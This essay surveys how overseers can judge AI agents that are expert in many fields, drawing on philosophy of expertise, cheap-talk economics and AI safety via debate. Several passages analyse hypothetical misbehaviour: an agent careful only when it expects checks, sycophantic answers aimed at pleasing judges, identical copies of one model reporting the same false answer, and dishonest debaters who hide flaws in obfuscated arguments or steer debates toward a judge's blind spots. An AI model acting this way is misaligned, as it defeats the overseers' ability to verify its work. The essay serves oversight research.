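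Human reviewers can supply independent agreement in case 1. In case 2, their approvals add little, by the same arithmetic. The chemist and the lawyer would each have approved their own chapter whether or not the cheapest legal dose harms children in old houses, so their approvals, separately or together, multiply the odds of that claim by roughly 1. In case 3, only other AI systems may be able to offer an opinion.

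### Arguments, credentials and interests

An argument can persuade a listener directly if the listener sees that its premises are true and support its conclusion. In case 1, specialists can judge an AI agent's work this way, but in case 2 perhaps nobody can follow the whole argument.

Goldman also thinks a listener who understands neither expert can judge them indirectly. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the listener may reasonably infer that the first knows more. He warns against relying much on quick, smooth replies, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who thinks an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one. An AI agent can produce fluent answers with almost no effort, so its fluency is even weaker evidence. An unanswered objection is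 more useful evidence, but it appears only if someone capable raises the objection, and an overseer who listens to one agent alone hears from no such opponent.

Credentials are also a form of agreement. In Goldman's account, examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider basic. An AI agent can take the exams in every field, which no human could. But an exam tests only a small sample of what a professional needs. Examiners trust the sample because human candidates have usually acquired the rest during their training, and an agent may not have. No board examines candidates on the joint effects of chemistry, housing and law, and in case 3 nobody could write the answer key for such an exam.

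An expert's interests are often easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that difference without knowing any oncology. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because consulting other experts in the field won't expose it. An AI agent that many professions rely on could spread one bias across all of them. Its developer's financial interests may be public, but few overseers can tell what biases it acquired in training.

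### What a track record can show

Goldman thinks an expert's record of past answers may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check this record, even though they may seem to lack the knowledge to tell which answers were right, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can assess it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can assess it) later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

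Some successes are stronger evidence of expertise than others because they are harder to achieve by luck. Someone guessing at random would answer ten yes-or-no questions correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Someone picking at random from ten thousand medicines, only one of which works, would succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Landing a spacecraft on the moon takes a long series of choices that nobody could plausibly guess.

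An AI agent's breadth makes this source more useful, because every user knows something they can test it on. A plumber can't test a surgeon on surgery, but can test the agent on plumbing before asking it about an operation. In *Cognitive Islands*, Nguyen describes a man with generally sound moral judgment who keeps misjudging what is racially insensitive. He makes a similar inference when he relies on his friend Jed in such matters, because Jed has judged well wherever the two can compare their views. If plumbers, nurses, tax lawyers and thousands of others all found an agent reliable in their own fields, it would be natural to trust it in fields that none of them knew.

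This inference assumes that reliability is fairly even across fields. Nguyen notes that the reasoning about Jed works only if the different parts of morality are connected. Testing an agent in a sample of fields can't settle whether its reliability is even, because the sample can include only fields in which somebody can mark the answers. Those are mostly the fields in which developers could find and correct the agent's mistakes during training, so we would expect it to do better there than elsewhere. If the sample could be drawn at random from all fields, 60 passes out of 60 would be strong evidence that the agent fails in fewer than one field in twenty, since an agent with that failure rate would pass all 60 less than 5% of the time.

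The same problem arises when a question combines fields. An agent may pass separate tests in corrosion, law and child health but never be tested on a question that needs all three. Users who know two fields can help, as can results that anyone can read, such as lead levels at the tap. An agent's long record of predicting such results is some evidence of how well it reasons across fields, even if no reviewer could follow the reasoning, and it is the best evidence available in case 2. In case 3 too, the record can grow only through results that later become exoteric.

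The inference also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it expects someone to check. A track record consists only of checked answers, so an agent that was careful only when it expected a check would have the same perfect record as one that was always careful. The record therefore doesn't favor either explanation. Similarly, if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to patients who are physicians, as the Swiss study of operations suggests, a physician's praise for a surgeon is weak evidence of how that surgeon treats everyone else.

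An overseer can also use hidden checks, which are questions that look uncheckable but have answers the overseer already knows, perhaps from an unpublished experiment. If the agent gave bad answers to one in ten questions it judged uncheckable, 30 hidden checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one bad answer. This works only if the agent can't recognise the checks and someone has the answers. In case 3, nobody has the answers yet, but the overseer could still record the agent's predictions and wait until some can be tested, since the agent may be unable to predict which ones those will be.

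A track record also belongs to a particular expert. Goldman thinks that people trained by proven experts probably share much of their skill, so novices can trust more experts than they could test. A new version of an AI model is perhaps more like such a trainee than like the same expert a year later. Its predecessor's record is some evidence of its skill, but the overseer would want to repeat at least some of the tests.

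### Fields without an outside test

In some fields, outsiders may never be able to tell whether an expert has succeeded. Nguyen calls a field obvious if it produces results that an average adult can judge, and subtle if it doesn't. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that aircraft rarely crash. His examples of subtle fields include particle physics and number theory, in which he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated rubbish.

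Outsiders can still test a subtle field if it is linked to an obvious one. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a "cognitive island", where only an expert can recognise another expert. He thinks morality and the appreciation of art are likely islands, and suspects that philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics are too. In what he calls "cognitive swamps", tests exist but are too obscure to help for a long time. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash.

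In fields that Nguyen calls cognitive islands, people have to use their own judgment of the subject to choose advisers. If that judgment is fairly sound, they will find good advisers who improve it. If it is badly wrong, they will choose advisers who share the error and make them more confident in it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. For example, a racist who sincerely looks for moral guidance will tend to find a worse racist. AI users might not even have to look for a like-minded adviser, because language models can be sycophantic, adjusting their answers to please the user.

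Islands also make it hard to certify experts publicly. Libertarian and progressive officials may agree on who counts as an economist but disagree about which economists are good, so they can't settle a dispute by asking the best ones. A government that wanted to license an AI agent to advise on ethics or economic policy would face the same disagreement about what makes an answer good.

The best reply to this pessimism is that few fields are completely cut off, and few people are complete novices. Nguyen accepts much of this. He describes a student who repeatedly finds, after thinking it over, that his adviser's arguments are better than his own. The student can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more, even in a field that is cut off. A specialist might recognise an AI agent's superiority in the same way, as long as they could tell better arguments from merely more persuasive ones.

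A working reactor is evidence for particle physics because the reactor would fail if the relevant physics were wrong. An AI agent that works in every field doesn't link the fields in this way, since its good advice about corrosion would be just as good if its moral judgment were terrible. The agent's work in a subtle field gets outside support only when something testable depends on that work. For instance, if the agent predicts that its new compound will decay within a day, a chemist who can't follow the reactions can still measure what is left. A computer can also check a formal proof in number theory for someone who can't read it. The utility couldn't use either method to decide how much money it should spend to avoid a small risk to a few children.

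### Does judging experts take expertise?

Levy (2024) raises a more general objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Levy argues that laypeople can't use Goldman's five sources well in any field where experts seriously disagree, because applying each source properly takes the expertise that laypeople lack.

Agreement among experts is a good example. People who reject mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. To judge that claim, a novice would have to decide whether the scientists are independent enough of one another. Scientists routinely rely on each other, with good reason. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and doubts findings that conflict with it. How much reliance is healthy varies from field to field, so Levy thinks that only insiders can tell when there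 is too much. In the worked example above, the utility would have needed to know how often Y agrees with X when X is wrong, which outsiders rarely know.

Track records are also hard for a layperson to use. A mechanic's record of successful repairs doesn't show that the repairs were needed, a problem common to all credence goods. Experts sometimes disagree even about what happened. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. A novice can hardly use a recession's death toll to score experts' forecasts when the experts themselves dispute it.

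Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, where they tend to be unreliable. According to Levy, a novice who chooses between disputing experts does much the same thing with less knowledge. He thinks people who rely on credentials, consensus and track records are extending trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts a university trusts its graduates. Someone who starts out trusting bad sources can check credentials just as carefully as someone who trusts good ones and end up worse informed.

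The best reply to Levy starts from his own concession that outsiders can sometimes read a track record easily. He adds that disputes with such records tend not to last, because people have already used the records to settle them. His point is therefore about long-running public controversies, the hard cases that remain after the easy ones are settled. An overseer deciding whether to use a new AI agent is in a better position, because the overseer can order a test, write down beforehand what will count as success, and read the result before anyone has a reason to confuse the issue. If the agent predicts lead levels for 50 named houses, the utility needs little expertise to compare the predictions with the measurements, though it might need some to choose the right houses.

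Extending trust may also be enough in case 1. A utility that has good reason to trust its own chemist can rely on the chemist's opinion of the agent's chemistry. In cases 2 and 3, there may be no trusted person to start from, and Levy's objection still largely holds wherever a test is impossible. He would focus on institutions that make the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. When towns grew too large for buyers to know their sellers, trade associations and government rules partly replaced personal reputation, and he thinks knowledge now needs an equivalent.

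### AI systems as authorities

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise and oppose the idea that accurate predictions oblige people to rely on a system. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with human experts against Boisseau's recent criticism. They say the comparison is meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and they suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For an overseer, deciding how far to defer to an AI system is more pressing than settling whether it counts as an expert.

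One answer is to defer completely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what Lange calls AI preemptionism, the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view also relies on track records, and Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski developed it earlier for human authorities. They argue that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will be wrong more often if you mix your own judgment with its verdict than if you simply defer.

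Suppose an agent answers 95% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the agent will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A user who always defers will be right 95% of the time, while one who overrules the agent in a random half of the disagreements will be right 82.5% of the time.

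The user's opinion is still useful. When the user and the agent agree, the agent's answer is right 98% of the time, compared with 89% when they disagree. A user who ignores their own view gets the same answers but can't tell which ones are about five times as likely to be wrong and so most deserve another check. This supports Lange's preferred view, that the user should treat the agent's verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with their other reasons. He adds that AI systems show few of the signs, such as hesitation or visible self-doubt, that warn people when a human expert has reached the limits of their expertise. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing what it says because it is an authority.

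Lange advises users to defer to the system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider. This is sensible advice for case 1. In cases 2 and 3, the question will usually lie outside anything that people have validated, so the overseer would have to withhold deference on the very questions where the agent's breadth could be most useful. Lange expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. He thinks those that come closest include narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical trials, and these systems are far from being expert in every field.

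Other writers ask whether ideas about human experts apply to AI at all. Most philosophers think giving testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. Some have responded by changing the concepts. Rico Hauswald, for example, defines an authority as anything that gives a strong enough indication of the truth. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, and that new definitions don't help anyone choose between two AI systems.

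Bell proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human giving testimony, then checking whether the comparison holds for the question at hand. A conclusion about human experts carries over if the features that support it have counterparts in the AI system and no known difference undermines it. Bell argues that, by this test, agreement, track record and bias matter for choosing between AI systems because, as with people, they bear on whether a source is likely to be right. The counterpart of a human expert's bias might be a gap in the training data.

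The thesis gives the same reading of an earlier argument by Amber Ross. Ross starts from Hardwig's conditions for deferring to a human expert, which include that the layperson can't do the reasoning or assess the evidence. Her version for AI requires that neither humans nor more transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, that transparent systems couldn't do it in practice, and that nobody can explain the AI system's workings in the time available. These are only minimum conditions. An agent working in case 3 could easily meet them all and still be wrong, so they don't help an overseer tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one.

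Bell lists several differences between AI systems and human witnesses, including the risk of hacking and the use of human feedback in training, but doesn't think they affect the choice between two systems. The training seems to matter a great deal for an agent that spans every field, because human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, and their approval is reliable only when they can judge the answer. An agent could therefore earn a good record on those answers by learning to satisfy its judges, and be much less dependable elsewhere. Bell accepts that the method is less suited to "hard" questions, which depend on how a system was built and trained. Whether a record in checkable fields carries over to uncheckable ones seems to be such a question.

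## Formal models of consulting several experts or setting them against each other

If an overseer can't tell from an agent's record how far to trust it on a new question, they can ask someone else. Economists have studied how a second opinion affects the first expert's incentives, and computer scientists have studied debates between two AI systems before a judge who knows less than either of them.

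### Shopping for a second opinion

In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (1993), the economist Asher Wolinsky modeled customers who can reject a diagnosis and pay to visit another expert. The experts are liable for solving the problem, but customers can't see which treatment they received.

In the earlier worked example, every expert under liability charged 5, whatever the problem. Suppose one expert uses this freedom to advertise only small repairs, at a price of 3, and sends everyone else away. Half of the customers who go there first pay 3. The other half pay for a second trip and then pay another expert 5. If the second trip costs less than 2, this is cheaper on average than going straight to an expert who charges 5, so everyone starts with the small-repair expert. The other experts then see only big problems, which cost them 6 each, and they have to raise their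 price to 7.

This is the kind of specialisation that Wolinsky found. The small-repair shop can't bill for a big repair because it doesn't sell one, and it would lose money by taking on a big problem. But customers now pay 5 on average plus half the cost of a second trip, so the extra trips are pure waste. An AI agent expert in every field would sell every kind of repair, so an overseer who wanted this discipline would have to create a specialist by restricting what an agent may do. For instance, the water utility could hire one agent that may only adjust the dose and must refer the utility elsewhere if the pipes need replacing.

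In Wolinsky's model, experts learn the right treatment without effort. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (2003), they have to work to reach a diagnosis, and customers can't see whether they did. The only evidence of care a customer can get is two experts separately naming the same treatment, because experts who guess almost never match. But if every expert took care, customers would have no reason to pay for a second opinion, and then experts would have no reason to take care. So in equilibrium some experts guess, and customers keep buying opinions until two agree. Price competition makes this worse, since a lower price leaves an expert with less to gain from a correct diagnosis. Even given that effort is hidden, the market does worse than it could, and a regulator could improve it by limiting price competition.

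A second opinion from an AI agent costs very little, which removes most of the waste in Wolinsky's market. The low cost doesn't make agreement between two opinions more convincing, though. Two careless experts in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model have no reason to give the same wrong answer, but two copies of one AI model may well do so.

### Dividing a question between two biased experts

An overseer who knows something about the experts' biases can do better than compare whole recommendations. Economists call advice "cheap talk" when the adviser loses nothing by giving it and it doesn't bind anyone. A single adviser whose interests differ from the listener's will not reveal everything through cheap talk about one number. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two advisers who both know the whole truth can be brought to reveal all of it, however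 large their biases, if the question has more than one dimension and the biases point in different directions.

Let the water utility choose two numbers, the dose of its new disinfectant and the budget for replacing lead pipes. Both advisers know the best value of each. Write the error in the final decision as (e₁, e₂), where e₁ is how far the dose is above its best value and e₂ is how far the budget is above its best value, in suitable units. The utility wants (0, 0). Adviser A has the bias (1, 0), so it wants the dose one unit too high and the budget exactly right. Adviser B has the bias (0, 1). Each adviser's loss is the squared distance between the actual error and the one it would like:

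A's loss = (e₁ − 1)² + e₂²

B's loss = e₁² + (e₂ − 1)²

The utility asks A only about the budget and B only about the dose. A can then change e₂ but not e₁, and its loss is smallest when e₂ = 0, whatever B does, so A tells the truth about the budget. By the same reasoning, B tells the truth about the dose. Each ends up with a loss of 1. If A overstated the budget by half a unit, its loss would rise to 1.25. A would still tell the truth if its bias were (100, 0), since it cannot affect the dose.

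Both advisers would prefer an error of (0.5, 0.5), which gives each a loss of only 0.5. They could promise each other to exaggerate by half a unit, but each would do better by breaking the promise, because A's best answer about the budget is the true one even when B exaggerates the dose. Battaglini's 1999 draft proves that with squared losses like these, honesty is the only equilibrium between the two advisers, so talking beforehand doesn't help them. Advisers who could bind themselves to the promise would still benefit from it.

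The biases don't have to lie on separate axes. If B wanted both numbers one unit too high, the utility could ask B for the dose and A for the sum of dose and budget, then subtract to get the budget. If B exaggerated the dose, the budget would fall by the same amount, and B would lose more on the budget than it gained on the dose.

This is close to the reverse of how people usually consult experts. Battaglini recounts that when the US House of Representatives debated clean-air rules in 1977, supporters of tighter regulation talked about health and their opponents talked almost entirely about jobs. Under the theorem's approach, the overseer would instead ask each side about the matter in which it has no stake, which requires advisers who know fields outside their own interests. Human specialists often lack that knowledge, but an AI agent with enough breadth has it. The overseer also has to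 know the direction of each adviser's bias, and a trained AI system's bias is harder to identify than a car maker's. Because each adviser is the only source on its own question, an honest mistake by either one would enter the decision unchecked.

### Two advisers with the same bias

If both advisers instead have the bias (1, 0), as one might expect of two copies of the same AI model, the utility still learns the right budget, since neither adviser wants to distort it. But it has trouble learning the right dose, because both advisers want to push the dose in the same direction and the utility has no neutral adviser to ask.

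Battaglini describes one of the remaining remedies, from Krishna and Morgan, which in this example means acting on the lower of the two reported doses. If the best dose is 3 and B says 3, A gains nothing by saying 4, since the utility will use 3 anyway, and A doesn't want to say 2. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If both say 4, the utility chooses 4, both advisers get exactly what they want, and neither has a reason to change its report. Small errors also undermine honesty, because an adviser who says 4 loses nothing if the other says 3 and gains if the other says 4 by mistake. The scheme also fails if the advisers report one after the other.

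The utility could instead threaten that, if the two advisers' reports differ, it will do something both would hate. Battaglini objects that the utility wouldn't want to carry out such a threat when the time came. The threat also wouldn't deter two advisers who give the same false answer.

Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, found a cleverer scheme. The utility divides the range of possible doses into 100 equal intervals and gives each a two-digit label. One adviser reports the first digit and the other reports the second. The utility assigns the labels out of numerical order, so that changing one digit always moves the dose by at least nine intervals. An adviser who wants the dose only one interval higher would overshoot badly by lying, so it tells the truth. The range of possible answers must be large compared with the biases, but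 the scheme works for almost any biases, including identical ones, and still works if there is a small chance that an adviser has the facts wrong. However, two advisers acting together could change both digits and name the next interval up.

All of these schemes punish an adviser who lies alone, but none protects against two copies of one model arriving at the same false report, which could happen without collusion.

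Formally, even a tiny difference between the biases restores Battaglini's theorem. If A wants (1, 0) and B wants (1, 0.01), the utility can ask A for the budget plus 100 times the dose, ask B for the dose, and subtract to get the budget. B could then raise the dose by one unit only by cutting the budget by 100 units, so B stays honest. But if A misjudges the dose by a tenth of a unit, the budget comes out wrong by 10 units. The more alike the advisers' biases are, the more their honest disagreements distort the decision. An overseer would gain more from two agents with clearly different incentives than from subtle questioning of two similar ones.

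### Noise, limited possibilities and a laboratory test

Errors of this kind have been a main objection to the theorem. Battaglini showed in 2004 that full revelation is still possible when each adviser observes the facts with some continuous error, but Ambrus and Lu point out that his proof requires a listener who initially considers every value, however extreme, equally likely. A utility doesn't meet that condition, because it always has some prior idea of a sensible dose. Levy and Razin found that full revelation isn't robust to noise under another assumption about what the advisers observe.

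Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) raise a further objection, which applies when some combinations of answers are impossible. Two reports can then contradict each other even though they are about different things. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, give the example of one investment adviser who argues strongly for stocks while another argues strongly for bonds, when no state of the economy would justify buying heavily into both. The listener then knows that something is wrong but not which adviser is responsible. The advisers' honesty may depend on the listener drawing a quite implausible conclusion in that situation, and Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation becomes much rarer if we rule such conclusions out.

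Lai and colleagues tested the theorem's logic with people. Two advisers saw which of four states was true (left or right, combined with up or down) and sent messages to a listener, who chose one of four actions. The advisers' interests conflicted with the listener's overall, but each adviser shared the listener's preference on one dimension if the other was held fixed. Listeners identified the true state more often with two advisers than with one. Their success depended heavily on what the advisers were allowed to say. When advisers could recommend any of the four actions, they often mixed honest advice on one dimension with noise on the other, which the listener had to filter out. When each adviser could speak about only one dimension, listeners almost always followed the advice, and advisers were honest significantly more often. Advisers became less honest again when the experimenters removed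 one of the four states, so that the two messages together could point to an impossible state.

Four states are very few, and in an experiment with a richer set of possibilities (Vespa and Wilson 2014, as summarised by Lai and colleagues), advisers usually revealed only part of their information and tended to exaggerate. The practical lesson for an overseer is to ask each agent one narrow question and ignore anything else it says, but the evidence that this works comes from games far simpler than a water plan.

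### How debate is meant to work

An overseer who doesn't know an agent's biases can't divide questions according to them, but debate requires less knowledge of those biases. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Since one debater's win is the other's loss, even two copies of one model have opposed interests, at least as far as they care about winning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without this strict opposition, debaters gain reasons to cooperate at the expense of accuracy. This could happen if both debaters preferred a high dose for reasons other than winning.

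Debate is meant to let a debater expose a lie by narrowing the dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a million-step calculation gives a certain result. Alice states the calculation's result at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They do the same with that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

The theory behind debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge working alone can settle questions that take a short calculation. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have a proof short enough to check. Each further round adds a reply, as in chess, where a player looks for a move that wins whatever the opponent does next. Irving, Christiano and Amodei show that if both sides play perfectly and the number of rounds may grow as a fixed power of the question's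 length, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They stress that this is only an analogy and don't expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the judge's scarce time a debate needs. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no entries, that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. In their cross-examination scheme, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that step's two inputs and its output, which are one bit each. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

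Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give a figure of about 20 queries for a question a million bits long, whatever its difficulty. Strictly, 20 is the minimum when the answer depends on every bit, and harder computations need somewhat more, though still a small number. The results assume that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge reads each bit correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

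### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited ability, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest one could exploit this. The dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a mistake, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, Bob may know from a simulation of the whole water network that lead will exceed the limit somewhere, while Alice defends the plan street by street through a thousand streets. If Bob has to name the bad street, his only option is to guess, and he will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. The judge then sees Bob attack a correct claim and lose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as a way for a dishonest debater to win against an opponent of equal ability.

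Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have written two papers on the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which debaters of limited ability can verify long computations with a constant amount of human judgment, but only for a restricted class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers a broader class. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In the example, Bob could give each of the thousand streets a 99.9% chance of being safe. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, but if the streets are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%.

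This protocol works only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the sub-claims change slightly. Alice's argument about the thousand streets is not stable. The protocol's guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how Alice chooses to cheat.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed these last two weaknesses. After Alice divides a claim, Bob can either show that the division is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose one sub-claim on which to continue. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the sound papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers.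 If Bob picks a paper at random from Alice's two thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one she misdescribed. If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, the rules don't allow her to win with that argument, because a single misdescribed paper would reverse the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

Li and colleagues call the measure of sensitivity ρ. It is 4 for the first argument because Bob's chance of catching a lie is one in four. When a debate goes through d levels of sub-claims, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ sub-claims, or nearly a million. For every individual question, honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

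Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, consulting it without using any information about how it works. A fundamentally better protocol would therefore have to use knowledge of how people judge, especially of where they go wrong.

### Judges who make the same mistakes every time

If a judge errs at random, debaters can correct for this by repeating the question. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the debaters choose which questions reach the judge. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that they can steer a debate towards the judge's blind spots. A judge who is wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong in every debate if a dishonest debater could always steer it to that 1%. A paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata calls this "judge hacking".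 According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that paper stresses how a judge performs on the worst claims a debater could reach, rather than on average.

The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests changing the rules to allow for the judge's errors. If the overseer believes the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that size. Alice then wins only with an argument that doesn't depend on any such set. The post concedes that this requires measuring ε on the right questions, because the judge's error rate on everyday questions is a poor guide to the error rate on the strange ones that trained debaters might produce. A commenter added that the questions relevant to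 a dispute may be such a small fraction of all questions that Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them, and even a true claim would then lose.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if the debaters find a type of question on which each juror is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three jurors is wrong about 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 75%. Juries therefore help only against errors that jurors don't share. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually perform as judges.

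### From a cross-field claim to a single step

Debate seems well suited to case 2, where experts exist for each part of a claim but not for the combination, because it could turn case 2 into case 1. For example, Alice might defend the claim that the cheapest legal dose of the new disinfectant is safe for children in old houses with five sub-claims, about the legal limit, the water chemistry at that dose, the protective layer inside the pipes, the resulting lead level at the tap, and the effect of that level on a child. If Bob disputes the one about the protective layer, the utility knows to call a corrosion specialist, who can settle it without knowing any law or paediatrics. When all five sub-claims have to hold, the sensitivity is 5, which is low enough for the rules of Li and colleagues to be practical.

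For this to work, somebody has to judge whether the five sub-claims together establish the original claim. Li and colleagues assume that a human can easily verify this step. In case 2 this is the step that worries the overseer, since in Washington the problem lay in a link that nobody had put on the list. Bob can help by naming what is missing. If Bob objects that the additive also attacks the solder in household plumbing, a vague worry about the whole plan becomes a question that one specialist can answer. This is better than asking specialists to approve their own chapters, because they no longer have to think of the question themselves. But Bob has to know about the solder. Opposed interests give Bob a reason to look for the gap, but Bob will still miss it if Bob and Alice share the same blind spot.

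A word can also mean different things in different fields. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, note that a debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last step wouldn't notice. In the water plan, "safe" is likely to be such a term, since it may mean below the legal limit to a lawyer and that no harm is expected to a toxicologist. Both could truthfully approve their sub-claims even though the conclusion is false. The overseer would need to set the definitions before the debate starts and show each specialist the whole chain of sub-claims, not just the disputed one.

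Some true claims will also lose. If the plan's benefits exceed its costs by only 1%, small errors in many different estimates could reverse the conclusion, and Bob can win by pointing that out. The utility then learns that the question is close, which is useful, but it doesn't learn which choice is better.

Case 3 is harder because the narrowing has to stop at something a person can judge. Chemists may be unable to follow the agent's argument that its new compound will decay within a day for either of two reasons. If the argument is merely too long, with each reaction familiar, debate could pick out the disputed reaction for a chemist to check, so the claim would not really belong in case 3. If single steps depend on ideas that no chemist yet understands, more rounds only lead to another step that nobody can judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a suggestion by Irving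 and Amanda Askell that debate improves a judge's decisions only once the judge has reached some minimum level of ability. Below that level, both debaters do best by being persuasive, and the true answer has an advantage only if it is also more convincing.

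## Market experiments with human and AI experts

Economic theory predicts that either liability or treatment verifiability can keep experts honest without anyone checking their work. Economists have tested this on students playing experts, on dentists and repair shops that didn't know they were in a study, and more recently on AI agents.

### Why liability worked and treatment verifiability didn't

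Dulleck et al. ran the first large experiment, with 936 students. In groups of four experts and four customers, they traded for real money over 16 rounds. The values and costs matched the earlier worked example, except that experts received 1.6 in any round when they didn't trade. The researchers switched four features on and off in every combination: liability, treatment verifiability, competition between experts, and reputation, which here meant that customers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before.

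In the simplest markets, each customer met one randomly chosen expert. Standard theory predicts that nobody will trade in such a market without a rule, and that experts will treat every customer honestly under either rule.

| Rule | Customers who traded | Possible gains realised | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% | 88% |
| Treatment verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% | Impossible |
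| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2% | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 3% | Impossible |

The possible gains are what people could earn in the market beyond what they would earn by staying out of it. Undertreatment is the share of customers with a big problem who get too little treatment, and overtreatment is the share of customers with a small problem who get too much.

Liability had almost all the benefits that theory predicted, while making treatment verifiable worked no better than having no rule. Without liability, customers earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. But experts were more honest than the theory assumes. Even with no rule, 27% of them supplied the right treatment in every round.

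In theory, treatment verifiability works through equal mark-ups, which give the expert no reason to prefer one treatment over the other. But only about 4% of price lists had equal mark-ups. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. With an honest expert, each side gains 3 on average at these prices, so they probably looked fair. But the mark-up is 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so the expert earns more by undertreating.

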